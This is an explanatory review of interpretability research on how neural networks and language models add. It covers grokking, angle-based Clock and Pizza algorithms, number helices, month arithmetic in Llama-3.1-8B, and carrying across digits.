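After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorised them. Its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low for thousands more passes, then climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this "grokking", a delayed and sudden shift from memorising the training sums to solving new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on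 vacation.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that their network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

On a clock face with 12 positions, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding these angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network doesn't need to divide by 12 and find the remainder, because a full turn returns to the same position.

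The network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and combines them with the identities

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y.$$

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.866) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.866), the coordinates of 60 degrees.

The last step is to score every candidate answer $c$ by how closely its angle matches that of the sum. The network does this on several circles at once. On a circle of frequency $k$, each step covers $k$ times the usual angle. For a modulus $p$, the total score is

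$$\mathrm{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

For 8 + 6 with a modulus of 12, frequencies 1 and 5 give these scores:

| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, 2, the highest score, but only by 0.134. On the circle of frequency 5, one step is 150 degrees, so 1 and 3 are far from 2, and their scores there cancel their scores from frequency 1. The next-highest totals are then for 0 and 4, each 1 below the total for 2.

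With a modulus of 113, one frequency gives a far smaller lead. The neighbours of the right answer score 0.998 at frequency 1, so the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 650 to make the right answer 2.7 times as likely as a neighbour. That takes large weights, and the training procedure included weight decay, a constant pressure to keep weights small. Choosing another single frequency only changes which candidate is the close rival. At frequency 14, it is the number 8 steps away, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost exactly one full turn of 113. A few frequencies together remove the close rivals:

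| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.30 |

These are three of the five frequencies the network relied on. The others were 41 and 42.

### How well the formula fits

A weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this weighted sum, the loss (a measure of error that penalises low confidence in the right answer) on addition problems not seen in training fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This improvement suggests that the part of the logits the formula leaves out is mostly noise.

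Ablation results are consistent with this algorithm. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

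This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for the heuristics in Llama 3, because a one-line formula for modular addition accounts for nearly all of the output on every possible input.

### What happens during grokking

Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to examine earlier stages of training. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the network's answers to the training sums came to depend more and more on the five frequencies, although its accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. The algorithm had therefore formed gradually before the sudden jump. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks didn't grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related explanation in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and weight decay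 favours the more efficient one.

Later work finds traces of the algorithm even in networks that fail. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks trained on data with too many wrong labels for them to generalise. One type of network got only 0.40% of sums right, but idealised networks built from the phases of its waves (how far each wave is shifted along) got 95.8% right. The phases must already have been in the failed network's weights, but the researchers supplied the clean waves, so the failed network was not necessarily close to working.

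Why training finds waves is less clear. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that just because waves can represent modular addition doesn't mean training has to discover them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives part of an answer. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and the frequency that is initially strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest until it dominates. This explains which frequency dominates, assuming frequencies are the right thing to track.

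### Clock and Pizza

Adding angles requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it reads by a weight that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks with a modulus of 59 and fixed the attention weights in some of them, so that attention could not do this multiplication. Those networks still learned to add, using a method the researchers named Pizza. They named the angle-adding method Clock.

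Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 on the 12-hour circle lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, again the position of 2. Other pairs with the same sum modulo 12, such as 1 and 1, have midpoints in the same or the opposite direction, so doubling their angles also gives 60 degrees. An MLP can double angles approximately using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons.

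The method has a weakness. If two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On the 12-hour circle this happens with 8 and 2 and also with 7 and 1, although the sums differ. More generally, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|,$$

so it shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite. A circle with a different frequency puts the same two numbers at a different distance from each other, which is another reason to use several.

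This weakness also provides a way to tell the methods apart. Zhong and colleagues compared a typical network of each kind:

| Test | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of small changes to either input | 33% | 99% |
| Variation in the right answer's logit among pairs the same distance apart, relative to all pairs | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

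Pizza uses only the average of the two points, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. In the Pizza network, the distance between the two numbers also largely determined the right answer's logit. With only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its errors clustered at particular distances, as the formula predicts.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention across many networks, the preferred method switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Not every network fitted this scheme. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular number representations. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those methods for future study.

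### What a single neuron contributes

In the network with a modulus of 113, 433 of the 512 neurons each have a single frequency that explains more than 85% of the variance in their activation. The output weights of a neuron with frequency 14 rise and fall about every 8 numbers, so the neuron favours answers roughly 8 apart. Someone who examined only that neuron would reasonably call it a heuristic, much like the neurons in Llama 3 that respond to multiples of 8.

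Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how such neurons combine in Pizza networks. Each neuron's wave has a phase $\phi$. Within a frequency, the phases are spread almost evenly round the circle, and the phase of a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice that of its input. Adding up the neurons then approximates an integral. In Yip and colleagues' notation, where $k$ includes the factor $2\pi/p$,

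$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the cosine score. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under a curve, and one can infer very little about the total from a single rectangle. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in another 150 transformers. They also used it to calculate limits on the MLP's error from the weights, without running the model on every sum.

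He et al. describe the process as a majority vote. In their two-layer networks, each neuron's output contains a signal that peaks at the right answer and noise that depends on the neuron's phase. When the phases are evenly spread, most of the noise cancels. In the idealised case they analyse mathematically, two false peaks remain, at twice each input. For 8 + 6 with a modulus of 23, the highest peak is at 14, with peaks half as high at 16 and 12. The right answer still leads by a wide margin if the weights are large enough.

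A short rule governs the hundreds of unreliable neurons whose combined outputs give the answer, which distinguishes them from a bag of heuristics. The rule specifies how the phases are spread and how each neuron's output relates to its input, and other neurons that followed it would produce the same total. A list of neurons with labels such as "answers about 8 apart" would miss this rule, even if every label were accurate. A language model could therefore contain hundreds of partial clues and still use a compact algorithm. Finding periodic neurons isn't enough to establish that it does, because the errors cancel only if the phases and weights fit together.

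### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Clock and Pizza, which different networks learn, may be separate algorithms or variants of one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues for a single algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem applies when a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor. The remainders on division by those numbers then determine the answer. For example, 8 + 6 modulo 12 can be worked out from remainders on division by 3 and by 4, since 12 is 3 × 4. The remainders of 8 and 6 on division by 3 are 2 and 0, so their sum leaves 2, and the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. On division by 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, so the sum again leaves 2, and the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

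The cosine formula can do the same thing. With a modulus of 12, frequency 4 repeats every 3 numbers and gives the full score of 1 to every number on the first list. Frequency 3 repeats every 4 numbers and gives the same score to every number on the second list. The number 2 is on both lists, so its total score is 2, and no other candidate scores more than 1.

A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors, so the exact theorem doesn't help. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use groups of numbers at which a wave has nearly the same value. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18. With a modulus of 67, the same frequency repeats every 6.09 numbers, and the wave's values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. The network can still find the answer where several such groups overlap.

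McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on how well randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For a modulus of 113, it implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores more than 10% below the right one. For a modulus of 12,769 (113 squared), eight frequencies are enough. A table of sums for the larger modulus would need about 12,769 times as many entries as one for the smaller.

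The researchers tested the account on transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. In the MLPs, replacing every neuron's input with fitted waves could preserve 100% accuracy. In the transformers, simple waves in each of the two numbers were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in the sum of the two. With a modulus of 66, all types of network favoured frequencies that divide 66 exactly.

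That last result is the most specific evidence for the remainder interpretation. The growth in frequencies supports the cosine formula equally well, because the proof is about how far apart sums of cosines are. The preference for exact divisors was also only partial. Networks often learned one frequency that divided the modulus alongside others that didn't, so the researchers gave up their original hypothesis that networks learn the exact theorem.

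In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared 703 trained networks and found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons were nearly the same in supposed Clock and Pizza networks. A Clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues also had the filled disc typical of Pizza. The team concludes that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, represented them in a different shape, which the team treats as a more general version of the same representation.

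Researchers disagree about which algorithm a network runs even when it has 512 neurons and they can inspect every weight and test every input. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail "algorithm" should cover. Clock and Pizza are different algorithms if the term includes how the network combines the two points. They are the same if it means only combining a few periodic clues until one answer remains, but that description is loose enough to fit many mechanisms. In the networks with circular representations, both sides agree on the waves and on how they add up to a score.

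### Why the result may not carry over

The training conditions favored a compact method. The networks trained on one task thousands of times, under pressure to keep their weights small, and the task itself is circular. Beckmann and Queloz count the result as a model discovering the principle that connects many facts, but acknowledge that it comes from a toy model. A language model learns arithmetic from examples scattered among text on many other subjects. Ordinary sums also don't wrap around at 113, so although circles appear in general-purpose models too, a circle alone can't determine whether the answer is 95 or 195.

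## Addition on circles in general-purpose models

In general-purpose models, the circles appear as periodic patterns in how individual layers score possible answers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found these patterns in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model that they trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. When the model added 15 and 93, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers and another raised those of numbers ending in 8. Most MLP layers also favoured numbers close to the correct answer, 108.

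These patterns are Fourier features, or positions on circles. A circle's period is the number of steps in one full turn, so on a circle of period 10, all numbers ending in 8 share a position. When Zhou and colleagues filtered the short periods out of the layers' outputs, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27.1%. Filtering out the long periods instead reduced it to 5.9%. Removing long periods from only the MLP layers made answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right, while removing short periods from only the attention layers produced errors smaller than 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku has much the same division between last digit and approximate size.

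The models learned the circles from ordinary text. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on only the sums developed no short-period features and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it number vectors from a model already trained on text. Still, periodic logits don't show how a model gets from the positions of 15 and 93 on the circles to the position of 108.

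### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for that step in three models without extra training on arithmetic. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J gets 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. (Pythia did much worse in the experiments by Nikankin and colleagues, which used larger numbers and no instructions.)

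They describe the vector for a number $a$ with nine quantities, which are the number itself and its two coordinates on each of four circles:

$$h_a\approx C\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \ \text{for } T=2,5,10,100\Big],$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. With a single circle of period 10, the numbers would lie along a spiral staircase that rises steadily and turns once every ten steps, so 46 would be directly above 36. This shape is a helix. In principle, its straight part can separate 95 from 195, which occupy the same position on all four circles.

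To test the description, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's real vector for a number with the one from the fitted helix. At the best layer, the real vector raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, a generic summary with the same number of dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial in $a$ by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

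They propose that GPT-J then uses the Clock method. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, which later layers turn into logits. The model could still complete 80% of the prompts when all but about 1% of the neurons were set to their averages. When the researchers replaced the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves in the two numbers and their sum, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

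One formula explains a good deal of this behaviour, but its central step is unconfirmed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two input numbers and for their sum. They suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but could not isolate that computation. The Pizza method would also produce the position of the sum, so the name "Clock" goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

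The helix for the sum also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models. The researchers suspect that Llama's neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream, let it add in other ways. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the generic summary for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$, so the model's number vectors probably contain structure that the formula leaves out.

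Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% exactly 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that failure to carry was not the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore looked for the fault in the later step that turns the helix into logits, where numbers 10 apart receive similar support.

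### From August to February

The most detailed study so far, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), examines Llama-3.1-8B, the model that fitted this account least well. It tests the model on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of 12, where it could turn six steps from August to February, much as a small network adds modulo 12.

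They also asked about weekdays and 24-hour times, with intervals of up to two full cycles. The model's errors are an early sign that it doesn't simply turn a circle:

| Task | Accuracy if the sum stays within one cycle | Accuracy if it goes past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

If a model represents months as points on a circle, finding the month four months after November is no harder than finding the month four months after January. A model that adds ordinary numbers needs an extra step for November, because 11 + 4 = 15 and there is no fifteenth month.

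To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to the final position. When they replaced either the starting point or the interval with the one from another question just before the MLP of layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer 93% to 99% of the time. Just after that MLP, replacing the starting month mostly failed, but replacing the result worked. The circle of 12 months was present at the word "August" throughout the network, but it didn't appear at the final position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the starting month and the interval.

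The strongest evidence comes from patching between different kinds of question. The researchers ran "6+8=" and copied the subspace that holds the result into an unrelated question about months. If the model answers month questions by first computing an ordinary sum, it should now output February, whatever the question was. On month questions, the patch worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without it. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of question.

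They then patched in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into plain sums. If the patch carries over the sum 8 + 6, the model should answer 14. It gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The patch never made the name of a month more likely. When the month was September, the model answered 9 if the month question summed to 9 and 21 if it summed to 21. A model that had already reduced the sum modulo 12 would have lost that difference.

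Many of the wrap-around errors arise after the addition. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching from that question into a plain sum gives 30, the correct total. Patches recovered the right sum for 63% of the months questions that the model got wrong. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts a sum to a month, such as 14 to February, so they can't explain why this step fails so often.

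Weekdays fit this pattern less well. Patches from weekday questions gave sums that were 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 of the week, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. The researchers have no good explanation for the numbering. However, the same neurons matter for weekdays as for the other tasks.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

After finding the layer, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to read the sum's position on circles of every period up to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then applied these probes to the questions about months, weekdays and hours and found decimal circles there too, although the natural periods would be 12, 7 and 24.

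The researchers also used the probes to change the sum. For "four months after March", they shifted the positions on the circles from 7 to 6, so that the model should answer June instead of July. Averaged over many prompts, this worked in all four tasks, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Results for individual prompts varied. The steering succeeded for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". The circles in layer 18 clearly affect the answer, but later layers seem to use other information too.

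The researchers next looked for neurons whose value vectors lie largely within the subspace that holds the result. They chose the cut-off by eye and found 28, or 0.2% of the neurons in the layer. With the same cut-off, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28.

| Task | Intact model | The 28 set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 |
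|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, intervals up to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, intervals up to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, intervals up to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

In the last column, the model is intact except for layer 18, so 28 neurons can provide most of what that layer contributes but can't add by themselves. Without the 28 neurons, accuracy on plain sums is still far above the 0.5% expected by chance, so other layers must also contribute to the sum.

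Naganna and colleagues had found that Llama models reuse neurons when a sum appears in words or code. Here the reuse extends to questions whose answers are not numbers. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found similar reuse in a much smaller model. In *Assign and Add*, they trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59, and it used the same MLP whether the prompt gave a number directly or through a variable such as b = 17.

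The 28 neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. In the period-5 group, each neuron's activation rises and falls every five steps as the sum increases, and its value vector points in some direction on the period-5 circle. Although no single neuron gives the sum's position on that circle, the group's value vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation, add up to one that points roughly at it.

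Researchers can partly see how the neurons combine the two numbers. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the interval. In one period-5 neuron, one reading responds to hours that are multiples of 5 and the other to intervals of 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the neuron multiplies the two. The identities behind the Clock method also multiply a factor from one number by a factor from the other, so this multiplication could be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark were missing. On plain sums, however, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings, and nobody has shown that their products add up to those identities.

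### 18 + 4 on six circles

On the circle of period 10, 18 shares the position of 8. Adding the angle for 4 gives a full turn plus two steps, so the sum must end in 2. The other circles work in the same way:

| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum | Candidates from 0 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All 50 even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2, 7, 12, … 97 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, … 92 |
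| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22, 72 |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22 |

Period 100 is enough to determine the answer. The shorter periods add no information in principle, because they all divide 100, but they make nearby numbers easier to tell apart. For example, 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, where a small error could turn one into the other, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

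Kantamneni and Tegmark illustrated the same problem with the straight part of GPT-J's helix. They fitted a line to the number vectors, and it explained 99.7% of the variance. But the fit wasn't precise enough to tell neighbouring numbers apart, so when they added numbers by adding positions along this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

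To see what period 2 contributes, suppose that each of the six circles scores candidates with the cosine formula from the small networks and that all six count equally:

| Candidate | Score with all six periods | Score without period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 21 or 23 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| 20 or 24 | 3.27 | 2.27 |
| 2 or 42 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

Removing period 2 leaves 22 in first place but shrinks its lead over 21 and 23 from 2.94 to 0.94. Its lead over the even candidates doesn't change. Feucht and colleagues observed the corresponding effect in Llama. Llama's period-2 group has just two neurons, one active when an even and an odd number are added and the other when two even numbers are added. Setting both to zero moved probability from the right month to neighbouring months of the wrong parity.

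The real model doesn't fully follow this scheme. When it answered "four hours after 18:00", the neurons for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed in the right directions, but those for periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive. The four active periods can't distinguish 22 from 2, and 02:00 is a possible time, so the model must have used something else to choose between them. The cut-off may have excluded some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues suspect this for a different reason, which is that with only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18, most of the extra errors on plain sums involved large numbers.

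The numbers 22 and 122 also share the same position on all six circles, since every circle repeats after 100 steps. This fits the odd answers that were 100 too high when the researchers patched from months into sums. Their explanation is that sums of months are always small, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit. For plain sums above 99, the model does need that digit, so it needs information about size from outside these six circles, such as the straight part of the helix.

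### Heuristic neurons as parts of a sum

The heuristic "the result is even" is also the period-2 part of a sum, and "the result ends in 2" is the position of 22 on the circle of period 10. Many of the modulo neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, could therefore be parts of addition on circles without their labels being wrong.

As in the small networks, these neurons differ from an unordered bag in how they fit together. A model that adds on circles should have a few fixed periods, groups of neurons whose arrows add up to the right angle, and specific errors when a group is missing. Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B shows all three, so calling this step of addition a "bag of heuristics" leaves out much of its organisation. It would be useful to check how many of the 28 neurons are among the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues selected in the same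 layer of Llama 3 8B.

Range neurons are harder to explain with circles. A wave of period 100 is high over a band of neighbouring sums, so it could look like a range on small numbers, but it is high again 100 steps later. If it followed this wave, the subtraction neuron for results from 150 to 180 would also respond to results from 50 to 80. The neuron for 250 to 259 responds to too narrow a band to look like a wave of period 100. These two neurons are in layers 24 and 31, so they may belong to a later stage that converts the sum into scores for individual numbers. That stage could itself be a collection of local rules. Some other heuristics, including those for multiples of 13 and identical operands, have no obvious place on the six circles.

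The evidence is also mostly about addition. In GPT-J, the helix works almost as well for subtracting 23 as it does for adding, but a shared representation of numbers doesn't guarantee that both operations use the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction rely on largely different neurons in Llama 3 8B. Among the 100 neurons most sensitive to each digit position, the overlap was 19% for the ones, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds.

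The best hint about multiplication comes from the mistakes of one small model. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B nearly 17,000 multiplications. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for picking a wrong digit at random. We would expect this if the model represented parity separately from the exact digit, and more reliably. But Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B did not show this pattern, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine the internals of any of the models. Qwen also writes its answer one digit at a time, so the result is not evidence about a single forward pass.

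### Which number structure a model learns

Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B, but the circles are much more widespread. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from three families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. Probes built from waves could also read numbers in ordinary sentences with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. At least one model, OLMo 2 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, deviates from the usual pattern, according to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025).

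Finding the frequencies is not enough to show that a model can use them. *Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. It then tests whether a linear probe can recover a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger peaks after training on the same text but scored close to 0.

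A frequency peak reflects averages. Suppose numbers ending in 7 have, on average, a slightly higher value in some coordinate than numbers ending in 6, but the values within each group vary by a hundred times that difference. The numbers as a whole will show a periodic pattern, but a single number's value will reveal almost nothing about its last digit. *Convergent Evolution* proves that a linear probe can succeed only if there is a peak, but that it can fail however large the peak is. This is a good reason to give interventions, such as the patching in Llama, more weight than frequency peaks.

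The transformer's score for the last digit depended heavily on the text. It fell from 85 to 29 when the researchers replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another passage, and to chance when they replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The peaks remained after both changes. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, from Muon to AdamW had a smaller effect, lowering the transformer's score to 72.

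In models trained only on addition, the tokenizer mattered most. It gives every number from 0 to 999 a single token, so a nine-digit number takes three tokens. Apart from a possible carry, each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, which pushes the model to learn periods that divide 1,000. With numbers of up to nine digits, models trained with either optimizer learned nearly perfect representations of remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

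When every number and every answer fitted into one token, this pressure disappeared. The probes stayed near chance, and the structure that emerged depended on the optimizer and the random starting weights. With AdamW, one model learned to solve new sums, but another with different starting weights never did. So learning to add doesn't always produce decimal circles, even in a transformer. The number system also matters. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16 the probes found no such remainders. The researchers attribute this to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller numbers with no common factor.

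## Longer numbers, carrying and written steps

The school method of addition works for numbers of any length, so adding longer numbers is the clearest test of whether a model has learned a general procedure. But a model that fails this test might still have learned one and apply it unreliably.

### Why the first digit is the hardest

Language models normally write numbers as people do, highest digit first. This makes some sums awkward:

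$$4{,}444+5{,}555=9{,}999\qquad\qquad 4{,}444+5{,}556=10{,}000$$

The two questions differ only in their last digit, but the answers begin with different digits. In the second sum the ones column makes 10, and the carried 1 turns each 9 to its left into another 10. The school method works out the first digit last, but a model has to choose it first, before it has any written steps to use.

A column whose two digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 8 or less never does. A column that adds up to exactly 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so long runs of such columns are rare, and a model trained on ordinary sums seldom needs distant columns to work out a carry.

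A transformer could work on several columns at once. Designers of adding circuits combine neighbouring columns in pairs, then combine the pairs, so that eight columns take three rounds instead of eight. A model with 32 layers should have room for this method, if it learns it in training. Going column by column takes longer as the chain of carries grows, but a forward pass can't take longer over a harder sum. *NCPU* (2026) describes a trained network, not a language model, that adds binary numbers over many time steps. Output bits that receive no carry settle within 6 to 9 steps, but a bit at the end of an eight-bit chain takes 33 to 35.

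Writing the answer backwards makes addition much easier, because each digit then depends only on its own column and one carry. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that this also helps with multiplying by a single digit, but does little by itself when both numbers have several digits. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a five-parameter transformer, designed by an AI agent, that got all 10,010 test additions of ten-digit numbers right. It can carry only because it reads back its own output. A transformer can therefore implement a very compact addition algorithm, but this example doesn't show what training produces.

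### Carries inside a forward pass

A model could follow the school's order within a single pass if early layers dealt with the ones column and later layers with the tens and hundreds. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for the order in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct forms a sum. This model gets 99.7% of three-digit additions right and 95.3% of six-digit ones. Yan used linear probes and the logit lens on the vector at the end of the prompt, with these results:

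| Information | Layers (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Form of the sum, such as whether the larger number comes first | Clear by about 14 |
| Carries from the ones, tens and hundreds columns | Rising from 14, nearly perfect by 19 |
| The total | Rising sharply around 16, nearly perfect by 19 |
| Separate digits of the total | Clear after about 25 to 28 |
| Correct answer as the top-ranked token | First appears between 23 and 31 |

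The three carries become readable at about the same depth, so the model doesn't seem to work through the columns in turn. That depth is also consistent with the experiments on single-token sums and on months, which found the addition at around layers 16 to 18 of closely related models.

Yan points out that this evidence is only correlational. The carries could be a by-product, since 7 plus another digit can end in 2 only if there is a carry. The order of the later stages is also doubtful. To read the total, a probe had to distinguish neighbouring sums such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, so that digit was already readable by layer 19. It may have appeared later in the test of separate digits because that test used a smaller dataset, with 1,000 problems in all, compared with 400 for each possible sum.

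Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, earlier described a parallel method in a one-layer transformer trained only on addition. For five-digit numbers, its training data included 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, the model uses three attention heads, one for each of three neighbouring columns. The first adds the two digits in the current column and ignores any carry. The second checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither. The third checks whether the column beyond that produces a carry.

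These heads have ten, three and two possible results, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each combination, though they did not confirm this by experiment. When they replaced the output of the head that adds the current column with its average, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

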